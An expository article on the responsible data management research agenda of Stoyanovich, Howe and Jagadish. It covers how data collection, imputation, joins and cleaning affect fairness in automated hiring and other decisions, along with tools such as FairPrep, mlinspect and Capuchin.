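# Responsible data management: the research agenda of Julia Stoyanovich, Bill Howe and H. V. Jagadish

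## The argument and how database researchers received it

Responsible data management is a branch of database research. Its researchers study how ordinary data handling (collecting records, cleaning them, joining tables, ranking results) affects the fairness and legality of decisions about people, and they build tools for inspecting and correcting those steps. In *Responsible Data Management* (2020), Julia Stoyanovich, Bill Howe and H. V. Jagadish set out a research agenda for the field and argued that database researchers should lead it.

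All three were database researchers themselves. Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, had served on the task force that New York City convened in 2018 to advise its agencies on automated decisions. Howe, at the University of Washington, had worked on systems for managing scientific data and founded its Data Science for Social Good program. Jagadish, at the University of Michigan, had headed database research at AT&T Labs and was the founding editor-in-chief of the *Proceedings of the VLDB Endowment*, which published the paper.

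Two more database researchers, Serge Abiteboul of Inria in Paris and Sebastian Schelter of the University of Amsterdam, later joined them. Stoyanovich, Abiteboul and colleagues (2022) rewrote the argument for computer scientists in general in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, again under the title *Responsible Data Management*. They reduced it to the claims that choices during data collection and preparation strongly affect how robust, fair and interpretable a system is, and that the people who build a system stay responsible for it after deploying it.

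### Automated decisions and the hiring funnel

Both papers deal with automated decision systems (ADS). The term had no agreed definition in 2020, and New York's task force had spent months trying to write one. Stoyanovich and colleagues offered five criteria. An ADS:

- processes data about people, some of which may be sensitive or proprietary;
- helps make decisions with real consequences for people's lives and livelihoods;
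- has the stated goals of improving efficiency and of promoting, or at least not hindering, equitable access to opportunity;
- combines human and automated decision-making;
- is subject to audits for legal compliance and, at least potentially, to public disclosure.

The list does not mention artificial intelligence. A spreadsheet formula may qualify, depending on its use, but a calculator on its own does not. In 2022 Stoyanovich and colleagues dropped the fifth criterion. They did not explain the change, but it fixes a weakness, since a hiring tool that no law subjected to audit might have fallen outside the earlier definition. They also made the definition's scope more explicit. It covers systems in which a human holds the final responsibility, which excludes fully autonomous machines such as self-driving cars. Advertising systems, actuarial models and even music recommenders are included,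 though music recommendation is hard to reconcile with the second criterion unless one counts the musicians' income.

The running example is hiring. In a 2018 report for the organization Upturn, Bogen and Rieke described hiring as a funnel with four stages, and the 2020 paper treats both the whole funnel and each tool inside it as an ADS. In sourcing, the employer attracts candidates through advertisements, job postings and personal approaches. In screening, the employer assesses their experience, skills and characteristics, sometimes before they have applied. In interviewing, the employer continues to assess candidates individually, and in selection it decides whom to hire and at what pay. Software rarely makes the offer, but it often rejects candidates. Candidates can also lose out as early as sourcing if they never see the advertisement.

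Stoyanovich and colleagues argue that identical code can treat people differently when their records differ in quality. An employer might defend such a process by showing that the same code ran on every application, but this would not show that applicants were treated alike. Groups that were rare in the past workforce leave few records for a model to learn from. Some groups leave certain fields blank more often than others, and survey data can be noisier for minorities. Any of these problems can make predictions less accurate for the people concerned, and reading the code would not reveal the cause.

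Problems of this kind arise during the data lifecycle, which runs from collection, cleaning and integration with other sources to analysis, use and eventual deletion. Stoyanovich, Howe and Jagadish objected that existing work on fair and transparent algorithms concentrated on the "last mile", the final stage, where someone trains a model on a finished table and applies it. A researcher who starts there can measure whether the model makes more errors for older applicants, but cannot easily find out that an earlier step filled in their missing years of experience with a number that was too low. The 2022 version adds a second lifecycle, that of the system itself, which covers what the system automates and why, whether it works as intended, and what unforeseen effects follow once people use it.

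### Three kinds of bias

To describe what can go wrong, the authors borrowed a classification that Friedman and Nissenbaum had published in 1996.

Pre-existing bias comes from society and is in the data before any system processes it. Suppose an employer screens applicants by their scores on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admission test. Average scores differ between racial groups. Someone who believes the test measures academic potential will see no bias in that difference, but someone who believes it largely measures access to preparation courses will. Stoyanovich and colleagues hold that data alone cannot settle the matter. They compare data to a mirror, which may be warped or may accurately reflect a warped world.

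Technical bias comes from the system's own operations. Their example is an application form on which gender is optional. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 men and 500 women apply, and 50 of the men and 150 of the women leave the field blank. The records then show 450 men and 350 women. A common way to impute, or fill in, missing values is to insert the most frequent value, here "male". The cleaned table then has 650 men and 350 women. Anyone who used it to check whether the interview list matched the applicant pool would accept a list that was 35 percent women as proportionate.

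Emergent bias arises when a system is used. If hiring managers trust the recommendations of a system that keeps favoring one demographic profile, the people they hire become the next round of evidence about who succeeds, and the workforce grows less diverse over time. The 2020 paper adds a story from Bogen and Rieke about a screening company whose model had picked out the name Jared and a history of high school lacrosse as strong signs of success. That story fits the category loosely, because the model had learned from records that predated its use. The fault looks at least as much like bad data as like feedback.

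The three kinds of bias call for different amounts of technology. Whether to correct pre-existing bias depends on beliefs that no experiment can test. Emergent bias develops largely outside the system, where its designers have little control. Stoyanovich and colleagues see no such ambiguity in technical bias. If an operation introduces a distortion, engineers should be able to measure it, trace its cause, try a repair and check whether the repair worked. Database researchers have the best claim to be useful on technical bias, and a weaker claim on the other two kinds.

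### Why database researchers should lead

Stoyanovich, Howe and Jagadish wrote that the data management community was "uniquely positioned" to lead the design and oversight of these systems, and they used much the same phrase in 2022. They gave three reasons for this claim.

The first reason is that database systems are a natural central point for enforcing rules. A database can already reject a record with an impossible date, whichever application submits it, and it could enforce a fairness requirement in the same way. The second reason is that database research combines theory with building systems, so database researchers can work out which trade-offs between legal requirements and efficiency are feasible and tell regulators. The third is that they think practically, which suits them to writing standards for audits and disclosure and building those standards into software.

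The first reason given for "uniquely" describes a classical database better than a modern pipeline, the chain of operations that turns raw data into a decision. Stoyanovich and colleagues themselves observed in 2022 that data scientists build the steps of a pipeline with different software libraries, and that data often changes form along the way, from tables to numerical matrices. Much of this work happens outside any database. They also noted that production systems typically lack a strong mechanism for provenance, the record of where data came from and what happened to it. A central point of control would therefore have to be built before anyone could enforce rules there.

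Deletion supports the second reason well. European data protection law lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, but database engineers have spent decades designing systems to accumulate data and never lose it. Honoring a request means finding every copy, keeping the remaining records consistent and tracing the data into anything derived from it, possibly including trained models. It may also conflict with other laws that require a company to keep transaction records. Few people outside database research would know how much work such a guarantee takes. The second reason is weaker for trade-offs between competing definitions of fairness, which researchers in machine learning and theoretical computer science had studied first.

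Researchers in other fields were also working on audit and disclosure. Some had already proposed standard documentation for datasets and models. Stoyanovich, Howe and Jagadish responded that people had to fill it in by hand and that database techniques could help generate it automatically. The lifecycle argument also had precedents, which the 2020 paper acknowledges, including a 2017 article in which the legal scholars Lehr and Ohm urged their colleagues to look at how data is handled before there is a working model. It would have been safer to call database researchers "well placed" than "uniquely positioned". The three researchers' wider position does not need the stronger claim, since they also insist that nobody can fully automate responsibility and that a person always remains accountable for the decision.

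### From a tutorial to the mainstream

Efforts to interest database researchers in responsible data management began well before 2020. Stoyanovich, Abiteboul and Miklau (2016) gave a tutorial, *Data, Responsibly*, at a European database conference in Bordeaux in March 2016, with the stated aim of drawing the field's attention to the subject. The technical work they presented came mostly from data mining and algorithms research, which suggests that database researchers had produced little of their own.

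Two meetings at Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science seminars, followed that year. The first, in April, gathered database theorists to choose research priorities. Abiteboul, Arenas and colleagues (2017) made ethics one of seven themes in *Research Directions for Principles of Data Management (Dagstuhl Perspectives Workshop 16151)* and asked how to push the measurement and enforcement of fairness "closer to the data", into the operations that select and combine records. The second brought database researchers together with social scientists, data journalists and people from policy organizations. Abiteboul, Miklau and colleagues (2016) judged in their report, *Data, Responsibly (Dagstuhl Seminar 16291)*, that the responsible use of data was not yet part of the mainstream research agenda in computer science.

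By 2018 that judgment no longer held for computer science as a whole. A young conference on fairness, accountability and transparency had 525 paid registrations that year and almost 400 people on its waiting list. Database researchers were mostly absent. Stoyanovich, Howe and Jagadish (2018) said so in *A Technical Research Agenda in Data Ethics and Responsible Data Management*, the description of a special session at SIGMOD, one of the field's two flagship conferences. They found the absence odd because database researchers "owned" the systems that produce the input to machine learning. The session did not yet suggest a broad following, since SIGMOD's page for it (2018) lists Howe and Jagadish as two of the four speakers and Stoyanovich as the moderator.

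Two months later, they planned a debate on the objections at VLDB, the other flagship conference. Stoyanovich, Howe and colleagues (2018), in *A Debate on Data and Algorithmic Ethics*, proposed a 90-minute panel in Rio de Janeiro with assigned positions, cross-examination and an audience vote. The panelists were to debate whether transparency is achievable when code may be a trade secret and data may be private, what the right definition of fairness is, and who is to blame when, for instance, a data-cleaning algorithm that promises only its best effort makes a mistake. More basic doubts concerned whether the field should be involved at all. Were fairness and transparency "soft topics" better left to policy? Would they dilute the field's core competence? And if fairness is a matter of designing algorithms, why is it a data problem?

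The organizers advocated the agenda and wrote these objections themselves, so the text is better evidence of the resistance they expected than of how many colleagues shared it. The objections are still reasonable. The imputation example answers the last one, because in it a routine database operation changed the apparent make-up of the applicant pool before any model existed. The charge of softness is partly right, and the authors had conceded that part by 2020, when they wrote that some decisions about bias rest on beliefs that no data can confirm.

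The objection that work on responsibility dilutes the field is harder to dismiss. Submissions to SIGMOD nearly doubled over four years in the 2020s, and senior database researchers have complained about the number of borderline AI papers that belong at other conferences. They did not single out work on responsibility, but with reviewers in short supply, database researchers have reason to ask what belongs in their field.

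After the debate, the subject became a regular item on conference programs. Jagadish, Bonchi and colleagues (2019) held a SIGMOD panel, *The Responsibility Challenge for Data*, on problems at every stage from acquiring data to presenting it. Stoyanovich gave a keynote at VLDB in September 2020 with the same title as the paper (VLDB, 2020). A 2022 tutorial, *Responsible Data Integration: Next-generation Challenges*, applied the argument to merging data from several sources. Stoyanovich (2023) repeated the complaint about the last mile in *Responsible Data Management*, a keynote to the Italian database community.

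The three original authors had meanwhile widened their subject. Drawing on a workshop in March 2020, Howe, Jagadish and Stoyanovich, in *The Future of Privacy is Data Equity*, distinguished four concerns, which they illustrated from the COVID-19 pandemic:

| Kind of data equity | Meaning | Pandemic example |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Historically underrepresented groups become more visible in the data | Unequal access to tests skews the count of confirmed cases |
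| Feature | The data includes attributes that reveal inequity | Without race or income, disparities stay hidden |
| Access | People across fields and levels of expertise can use the data | States share case data so that others can check it |
| Outcome | Someone monitors and limits harm after deployment | Contact-tracing apps may expose patients to stigma |

The second row is in tension with the usual privacy advice to record as little as possible, and the statement acknowledges that sharing sensitive data carries risk. It proposes a "fire alarm" exception for emergencies, under which an organization could release data quickly if it asserted that it had evidence that the benefits outweighed the harms and agreed to an investigation afterwards. The statement extends the agenda beyond decision systems to the institutions that share data, where software can solve only part of the problem.

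Senior database researchers meet about every five years to take stock of their field. At the last meeting before the 2020 paper, held in Seattle in the fall of 2018, they treated responsible data management as a recent direction. In their report, they discussed it briefly under data governance and mentioned working with other research communities to reduce bias. After the next meeting, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in October 2023, Ailamaki, Madden and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Cambridge Report on Database Research* that the subject had joined the field's "mainstream research agenda" over the previous decade, citing the many keynotes, tutorials and papers at leading venues.

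Stoyanovich co-wrote the report, and its case for responsible data management closely follows the 2022 article, even repeating the phrase "last mile", so it is not an independent assessment. But dozens of prominent database researchers also signed it. They changed one detail, describing the database community as "perhaps a natural choice" to lead, a much more modest claim than the article's "uniquely positioned".

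The gaps that Ailamaki and colleagues listed also qualify the word "mainstream". They called for ways to judge data quality by the task at hand and by measures such as fairness, and for better techniques to improve quality through acquisition, cleaning and preprocessing. They wanted provenance that follows data through its lifecycle and serves auditors and affected individuals as well as data scientists. They also asked for teaching materials that make engineers consider the context in which people will use their systems. Most of this was on the agenda in 2020, and although the field has accepted the questions, its leaders consider many of them open.

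Other signs point to a moderate following. Database Paper Browser lists 21 papers in its collection that cite the 2020 article *Responsible Data Management*, though an index of database papers will miss citations in law or machine learning. Leilani Battle, a contributor to *Where Does Academic Database Research Go From Here?* (2025), thought that database researchers often still see themselves as humble workers on a low layer of the system, with no responsibility for what others build on top. Battle hoped that ethical data systems would become "a more active topic", which suggests that Battle did not regard the subject as fully established.

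The evidence so far concerns research, and there is much less evidence that companies have built the agenda into their products. In their review of the field's recent commercial and open-source successes, Ailamaki and colleagues name cloud databases such as Snowflake and BigQuery and free systems such as PostgreSQL and DuckDB, but no tool for detecting bias or for any other part of responsible data management. The omission proves little, since the review is mostly about database engines. Still, the report's claim about the mainstream applies to what researchers publish, and not necessarily to what employers or software vendors run.

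More recent proposals come from researchers who did not write the original agenda. In *A Conceptual Model for Context Awareness in Ethical Data Management*, Quintarelli, Schreiber and colleagues (2025) observe that the right rule depends on the situation. Their method pairs a tree of possible contexts with a tree of ethical requirements, and the chosen combination determines how to prepare the data before anyone queries it or trains a model on it. For example, a company deciding which clerks to promote to manager would rank them by performance alone if it required equality. If it required equity, it would first check how gender or another attribute is distributed among clerks and current managers, and possibly rebalance the data.

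Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RAIDS*, discuss data systems in which language models turn query results directly into recommendations and actions. They argue that existing safeguards, such as documentation, provenance and audits, often "sit beside execution", recording a problem without changing what the system does next. In their design, every operation in a pipeline would return its output with a statement of whether the evidence is sufficient, whether the result respects limits such as privacy and fairness, and what the system may do next. A health analytics system could then answer when the evidence is strong, call in a human when the stakes are high, and stop automatic processing when a risk of discrimination remains. Yang and colleagues present this as a vision and have not built the system. The first problem on their research agenda is how to represent this information in a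 form lightweight enough to pass along with the data.

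## Bias introduced while collecting and preparing data

### Groups with too few records

A dataset can disadvantage a group before anyone cleans it because it holds too few of the group's records. Stoyanovich and colleagues described two ways this happens. If Black Americans make up 13 percent of the population but 2 percent of the records a model learns from, the data under-represents them. If Native Americans make up 0.2 percent of the records, the data may match the population exactly, but the model can still ignore them as outliers because they are so few.

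In a set of 10,000 records, those shares would amount to 200 Black and 20 Native American people. Collecting ten times as much data in the same way would raise the Native American count to 200, which might be enough to learn from, but the Black share would still be 2 percent.

Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, consider absolute numbers of records. They define a pattern as a description that fixes some attributes and leaves the rest open, such as "widowed and Hispanic, of any age and sex". The coverage of a pattern is the number of records that match it, and a pattern is uncovered if that number falls below a chosen threshold. A statistical rule of thumb is to set the threshold at around 30. At that threshold, the 20 Native American records are too few and the 200 Black records are sufficient, so a dataset that badly under-represents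 Black people would pass a coverage check, and someone would still have to compare the data with the population to find the problem.

Checking one attribute is easy, but the number of patterns grows exponentially as attributes combine. Thirteen yes-or-no attributes produce about 1.6 million patterns, since each attribute can be yes, no or unspecified. Asudeh and colleagues narrow the search by using the fact that if a dataset has too few widowed Hispanics, it also has too few widowed Hispanic women over 60. The search can therefore skip every more specific version of an uncovered pattern, and the output lists only the most general gaps. Even this list can grow exponentially with the number of attributes. In a sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes and a threshold of 50, the list contained several thousand patterns, though fewer than 40 involved just two attributes.

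Filling every gap would cost too much, so the data owner chooses a level of detail, such as all pairs of attributes. One new record can help fill several gaps at once. For example, a widowed Hispanic man over 60 counts toward "widowed and Hispanic", "Hispanic and over 60" and "widowed and over 60". Finding the smallest set of profiles that matches every gap is computationally intractable in general, so Asudeh and colleagues use a greedy method. They pick the profile that matches the most remaining gaps, cross those gaps off and repeat. A human expert decides beforehand which attributes matter and rules out impossible combinations, such as pregnant men.

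They tried this on records of 6,889 criminal defendants that the news organization ProPublica had published while investigating COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. With four attributes (sex, age, race and marital status) and a threshold of only 10, they found 65 general gaps. The data included two widowed Hispanic defendants, both of whom had offended several times.

To see whether gaps matter, the researchers trained a decision tree on the same four attributes. It classified 76 percent of a random test sample correctly. The data included 100 Hispanic women, and the researchers set 20 of them aside as a test group. They trained the model on everyone else plus 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 of the remaining Hispanic women. With none, the model classified fewer than half of the test group correctly. Accuracy for the group rose as they added records, with the gains slowing at around 40, while overall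 accuracy stayed at 76 percent.

The demonstration is clear but very small, since each woman in the test group moves the group's accuracy by five percentage points. The researchers also derived the "reoffended" label from the number of prior offenses, so the model was inferring past offenses rather than predicting future ones. Another result suggests that no single coverage threshold will suit every group. When the researchers removed all women in the "other races" category from the training data, accuracy for those women was 39 percent, but when they removed the men in that category, accuracy for the men was 59 percent. They attributed the difference to the men's greater resemblance to the people who remained. Stoyanovich and colleagues therefore wanted coverage goals to depend on how well a particular prediction has to work. Employers face a further obstacle because they have no performance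 records for people they never hired.

### Blanks, filters and joins

Data preparation can distort group proportions even when collection has gone well. In a smaller version of the application-form example, 5 of 50 men and 20 of 50 women leave their gender blank, so the data contains 45 men, 30 women and 25 blanks. Filling in the blanks with the most common value, male, changes this to 70 men and 30 women.

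The error carries over into any later check for discrimination. Suppose the employer interviews 10 of the men and 5 of the women, for true rates of 20 and 10 percent. If the interviewed women left the field blank as often as the other women did, two of the five now count as men. The cleaned table shows interviews for 12 of 70 men (17 percent) and 3 of 30 women (10 percent), so the gap looks smaller than it is. Keeping the blanks as a separate category would have preserved the original rates among people who answered.

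More sophisticated imputation still fails in some cases. Methods that predict a missing category often consider only the most frequent categories, so they never assign anyone to a small group. A method that can choose only between "male" and "female" will mislabel a non-binary applicant who left the field blank for lack of a suitable option. If a homeless applicant leaves the address field blank, there is no correct value to fill in.

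How much harm a filling rule does depends on why the values are missing. Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues (2025), in *Still More Shades of Null*, explain the standard classification, which comes from the statistician Donald Rubin, with a form that asks applicants for their salary. Here X stands for the full data, including the values nobody can see, and R for the record of which values are missing:

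- **Missing completely at random:** clerical errors erase some salaries, whoever the applicant is. The chance of a gap does not depend on the data, so P(R | X) = P(R).
- **Missing at random:** applicants with less experience withhold their salaries more often, and the table records experience. The chance of a gap depends only on values that are present, so P(R | X) = P(R | X observed).
- **Missing not at random:** applicants with low salaries withhold them because they are low, and nothing else in the table accounts for it. The chance of a gap depends on the hidden value itself.

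Replacing missing values with the most common value makes most sense when the values are missing completely at random. But people usually have a reason for leaving a personal question blank, and the recorded data alone cannot show whether the missing values differ from the recorded ones.

Selection and join, two of the most common database operations, can also change each group's share of the data without using a protected attribute. A selection keeps only the records that meet a condition. Keeping people whose ZIP code is 10065, an affluent part of Manhattan, is likely to change the racial make-up of the data even though race is not part of the condition. A join combines tables by matching records, and commonly drops those without a match. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hospital lists 100 patients under 30 and 100 over 60. If 40 of the younger patients and 90 of the older ones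 have clinical records, a join that drops the rest reduces the younger group from 50 percent of the data to 31 percent.

Stoyanovich and colleagues give the example of a pipeline that uses a ready-made dictionary to convert names into numerical vectors. The dictionary lacks many rare, non-Western names, and a later step drops records without a vector, which removes a larger share of records from some ethnic groups than from others. Analysts also often rebalance training data by discarding records at random until it has as many successes as failures. According to *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems* (2019), this can have undesired effects on fairness.

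### FairPrep and mlinspect

To measure such effects, researchers first had to fix how they ran experiments. In *FairPrep*, Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) inspected the code of a well-known comparison of fairness methods and found that it chose model settings using the test data, which should stand in for people the system has not yet seen. The comparison also discarded every record with a missing value, so its findings might not hold for people with incomplete records.

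Their framework, FairPrep, prevents users from accessing the test data. It fits an imputation rule on the training data alone, then applies it to the test records. Each step (resampling, imputation, scaling, the fairness method, the model) is a separate component with a standard interface, so a researcher can replace one and keep the others constant.

Schelter and colleagues ran three experiments with it. In 1,344 runs on credit data for 1,000 Germans, tuning the models' settings often raised accuracy and made the fairness scores vary less between random splits of the data. The researchers suspect that untuned models partly caused the unstable results in earlier studies. On 118 records from a legal dispute over firefighters' promotions, logistic regression often did worse than a coin toss when the numerical columns were not on a common scale, but decision trees were unaffected.

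The remaining experiment used 1994 US census data with missing values to predict who earns more than $50,000. Native country was blank four times as often for non-white people as for white people. Over 530 runs, the researchers compared dropping incomplete records with filling in the missing values. Imputation let the models classify people they would otherwise have had to skip, and the models were more accurate for these people than for those with complete records. This was because only 14 percent of the incomplete records belonged to high earners, compared with 24 percent of the complete ones, so a guess of "low income" was right more often.

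Including the imputed records had no significant effect on disparate impact, the ratio between the groups' rates of favorable predictions. Filling in missing values with a deep-learning imputer also did not lead to significantly more accurate predictions than filling them in with the most common value. Schelter and colleagues concluded from their experiments that the choice of cleaning method can change how well fairness methods work, but this experiment gives that conclusion little support.

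FairPrep requires people to build their experiment inside the framework, but most data scientists already have their own code. In a 2022 article, Stoyanovich and colleagues describe a hypothetical example, Ann, who works at a job-search platform. Ann trains a model to match people with openings, partly by estimating the salary they would expect. She fills in missing values with the most frequent value, a common setting in scikit-learn, a standard Python library for machine learning. Her model is less accurate for older job seekers and often matches them with jobs that pay less than they would expect. This happens because older people left "years of experience" blank more often, fearing age discrimination, and the values filled in for them were too low.

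Such a bug is hard to find in a pipeline that mixes several libraries, so Grafberger and colleagues built mlinspect to help. It extracts a graph of the operations from ordinary Python code that uses scikit-learn or pandas, a library for handling tables. The graph is much like the plan a database system makes for a query. mlinspect then measures properties of the data after each operation, such as the share of each protected group. In the application form example above, it would show 45 men, 30 women and 25 blanks going into the imputation step and 70 men and 30 women coming out.

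A check on group shares would miss Ann's bug, because filling in years of experience changes what the table records about older people, not how many of them it contains. To catch the bug, she would need to compare the distribution of experience within each age group before and after the step, which she would do only if she already suspected that column.

mlinspect is still the best available answer to the objection that most data preparation happens outside any database. It lets database researchers apply one of their techniques to the code that prepares the data, without requiring data scientists to move their data or rewrite their pipelines. But the answer is only partial, because the tool must recognize the libraries a pipeline uses and cannot inspect what someone did in a spreadsheet before the Python code began. It also needs the protected attribute, which many employers do not collect.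 Above all, it is a debugger, and a person has to decide whether a change in group shares is a mistake. A filter that keeps only licensed nurses will sharply reduce the share of men, which may be entirely proper for a nursing job. Stoyanovich and colleagues call mlinspect a necessary first step.

### Whether cleaning makes decisions fairer

In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making* (2023), Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues tested whether routine cleaning helps the groups that careless preparation can harm. They used three types of model and five public datasets on income, credit and heart disease, each with between 1,000 and 378,817 records. The figures here come from their extended version, published in 2024.

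They first asked whether disadvantaged groups have worse data. The disadvantaged group had more missing values in four of six comparisons, but they found no consistent pattern for outliers (extreme values) or label errors (wrongly recorded outcomes). Those errors may really be spread evenly, or the standard detection methods may overlook errors in minority records. The researchers could not tell which without a verified, correct version of the data.

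They then trained and evaluated 26,400 models, with and without automated repairs, and used two measures of fairness. Equal opportunity compares how often each group's deserving members receive the favorable decision. Predictive parity compares how often the favorable decisions in each group are correct. The table gives the share of configurations in which a repair made a statistically significant difference, for groups defined by a single attribute such as sex:

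| Type of repair | Accuracy: worse / better | Equal opportunity: worse / better | Predictive parity: worse / better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 13% / 44% | 37% / 15% | 22% / 31% |
| Outliers | 48% / 22% | 49% / 4% | 24% / 15% |
| Label errors | 24% / 62% | 5% / 81% | 48% / 33% |

Across both fairness measures, cleaning worsened fairness in 212 of 636 configurations, improved it in 108 and made no significant difference in 316. Guha and colleagues concluded that automated cleaning is more likely to harm fairness than to help it. That is true of the total, but mostly because of outlier repair. In the remaining configurations, cleaning worsened fairness in 75 and improved it in 73. The most harmful outlier rule flags any value far outside the middle half of a column, and it probably flagged many correct values. Correcting label errors had the most favorable results, but it was tested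 in only 21 configurations for each measure.

For missing values, "without repairs" meant deleting incomplete records from the training data, because most models cannot handle blanks. The first row of the table therefore compares filling in missing values (imputation) with deleting the records that lack them, and neither is equivalent to having the right data. The results changed again when the researchers compared people who were disadvantaged in two ways, such as Black women, with people who were privileged in both. In that comparison, imputation improved predictive parity in 52 percent of configurations and worsened it in 6 percent.

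The study supports the claim that early stages matter, since routine choices significantly changed fairness in about half of the configurations. It gives much weaker support to the idea that cleaning is a remedy. A good choice usually existed. In 37 of 40 combinations of dataset, error type and fairness measure, at least one technique did not worsen fairness, in 23 at least one improved it, and in 17 it was possible to improve fairness and accuracy together. When a categorical value was missing, marking it as missing helped more often than filling in the most common value. But an engineer could find the right technique only by training models and measuring their decisions, which happens in the final stage, after the data has been prepared.

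Arif Khan and colleagues started with seven complete datasets and deleted values themselves, so that they would know the true values. They usually deleted values from 30 percent of records, in patterns meant to be realistic. In a diabetes dataset, for example, they deleted answers about exercise more often for people who had reported little of it. They then compared 15 ways of handling the missing values, using six types of model and 29,736 pipelines.

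When values were missing in the same way in the training and test data, most imputation methods produced models about as fair or unfair as one trained on the complete data. Deleting incomplete records was generally the worst option for accuracy. The slower methods were not clearly worth the extra training time. On the largest dataset, the slowest took about 29 hours to train and the simplest took about a second, yet the simple statistical methods remained competitive in some settings.

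They found that whether a method filled in missing values equally well for both groups did not predict whether the resulting model treated the groups equally. On the German credit data, five methods that differed widely on the first measure led to models with almost the same gap between groups. This makes it harder to catch bias by inspecting the data midway. Tools such as mlinspect can still show which step changed the data, but the size of the change is a poor guide to its effect on decisions.

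Fairness became much less predictable when the test data differed from the training data in how many values were missing or why they were missing. In the detailed results, which come from the diabetes dataset of 952 people, one of the most accurate imputation methods preserved fairness under some combinations and worsened it under others, with no consistent trend. An employer could cause such a shift just by making a question on its application form optional.

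## Correcting data and rankings for existing inequality

Even perfectly collected and cleaned data can carry pre-existing bias, which originates in society. This bias is harder to correct than a bad imputation step because people disagree about whether anything is wrong.

### What data alone cannot show

Stoyanovich and colleagues compare data to a mirror's reflection of the world. Someone who sees only the reflection cannot tell whether the mirror, the world or both are warped. Suppose the women in a company's records have lower performance ratings than the men. The ratings alone cannot establish whether managers underrated the women (a warped mirror), the company gave them worse assignments so that they achieved less (a warped world), or both.

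The comparison also shows the limits of a technical fix. People have to decide how the world ought to be, because no dataset contains the answer. Changing the reflection also doesn't change the world. If the company adjusts the ratings before deciding on promotions, the decisions may be fairer, but the women still have the worse assignments.

Friedler and colleagues gave a more formal account in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016). They describe a decision as a path through three spaces. The construct space holds what an employer would like to know, such as an applicant's grit and knowledge of the job. The observed space holds what the employer can measure, such as college grades and years of experience. The decision space holds the outcomes, here "hire" and "reject". Nobody can observe the construct space, so any claim that a decision is fair depends on an assumption about it. Friedler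 and colleagues call such assumptions worldviews, and they describe two extremes:

- **What you see is what you get:** measurement introduces almost no distortion. Applicants who differ on paper differ to nearly the same degree in reality.
- **We are all equal:** the groups do not really differ in the qualities that matter, so differences between groups in the records come from the way those qualities were measured.

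These worldviews concern the data more than the world the data describe. In the company with unequal assignments, the ratings might accurately record what each person achieved. Someone could still object to using them, but would have to say that the construct of interest is what the women could have achieved. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) also points out that Friedler and colleagues define both structural bias and non-discrimination by comparing something observable with something unknowable, so nobody can measure either one directly.

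### From a belief to a remedy

In the SAT example, the choice of remedy depends on the employer's worldview. An employer who trusts the mathematics score has no reason to adjust it. For an employer who thinks the score mostly reflects access to preparation courses, Stoyanovich and colleagues suggest selecting the top performers in each racial group, using a more sophisticated fair ranking method, or ignoring the score altogether.

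The belief that all groups are equal leads most directly to statistical parity. If half the applicants are women, half the people invited to interview should be women, even if they look less qualified by conventional measures. This is easy to enforce, but Stoyanovich and colleagues call it a blunt instrument because it does not specify which women to invite. An employer could meet the requirement by picking them at random.

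Theories of equality of opportunity give more guidance. Heidari and colleagues, whose work the 2020 paper draws on, separate a person's circumstances, such as the wealth of their parents, from their effort, which can justify unequal outcomes. The theories differ in what they let an employer use:

- The libertarian version allows every attribute.
- The formal version rules out race and gender but allows attributes that stand in for them, such as a ZIP code.
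- The Rawlsian version, named after the philosopher John Rawls, holds that people who make equal efforts should have equal prospects whatever their circumstances.
- The luck egalitarian version measures effort within each group, so two people at the same percentile of their own groups have made the same effort.

Suppose a score of 640 puts one applicant in the top tenth of a group with little access to preparation courses, and 720 puts another in the top tenth of a group with ample access. The second applicant ranks higher under the formal version, while the two rank equally under the luck egalitarian version. The luck egalitarian version also determines whom the employer should choose from each group, which statistical parity does not. But it depends on scores ranking people correctly within a group, which they will not do if the group's richer members bought the courses.

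### Can anyone check a worldview?

Stoyanovich, Howe and Jagadish wrote that beliefs of this kind "cannot be checked empirically or falsified" and that people can only state them as axioms. One of their examples suggests that this claim is too strong. Lum and Isaac found that two areas of Oakland, California, with non-white and low-income populations had 200 times more drug arrests than other areas. Yet according to estimates based on a 2011 national survey of drug use, users were spread almost evenly across the city, apart from differences in population density. Police were also known to patrol low-income neighborhoods more often.

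The survey makes it hard to believe that the arrest records show where people use drugs. The survey has faults too, since respondents may hide their drug use, the figures for Oakland are estimates, and some arrests may be for selling drugs, which a count of users does not measure. But a second source with different faults can still make a belief about the first much less plausible.

The claim holds for the moral part of a worldview, since no survey could establish whether an employer should compensate for unequal schooling. But how closely a record matches what it represents is a factual question, even if it is often a hard one. The 2022 article leaves some room for this, because it asks people to state whether they have assumed a distortion or verified it with outside evidence. An employer or a police department should therefore look for a second measurement before treating its worldview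 as an axiom.

### Repairing the table

A remedy also has to distinguish discrimination from harmless differences, and comparing overall rates can mislead. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44.3 percent of the men who applied to its graduate programs and 34.6 percent of the women. But women tended to apply to departments with lower admission rates, and a comparison within departments showed a slight advantage for women.

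Conversely, a college can admit men and women at equal overall rates even though its departments discriminate. In a hypothetical college with two departments, A admits 80 percent of men and 20 percent of women, and B does the reverse. If 20 of 100 men and 80 of 100 women apply to A, and the rest apply to B, the college admits 32 men and 32 women.

Both examples come from Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Capuchin*, who include Howe. Their approach asks by what route a protected attribute influences an outcome. The user divides the other attributes into admissible ones, through which that influence is acceptable, and inadmissible ones. In the Berkeley case, choice of department might be admissible and hobbies inadmissible. A decision procedure is then fair if switching the protected attribute makes no difference once the admissible attributes are fixed:

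P(O = o | do(S = 0), do(K = k)) = P(O = o | do(S = 1), do(K = k))

S is the protected attribute, O is the outcome, and K is any set of attributes that includes all the admissible ones. "Do" means setting an attribute's value by intervention, rather than selecting people who already have that value. The 2020 paper calls this rule interventional fairness. Salimi and colleagues use that name only for the strict case where no attribute is admissible, and call the general rule justifiable fairness.

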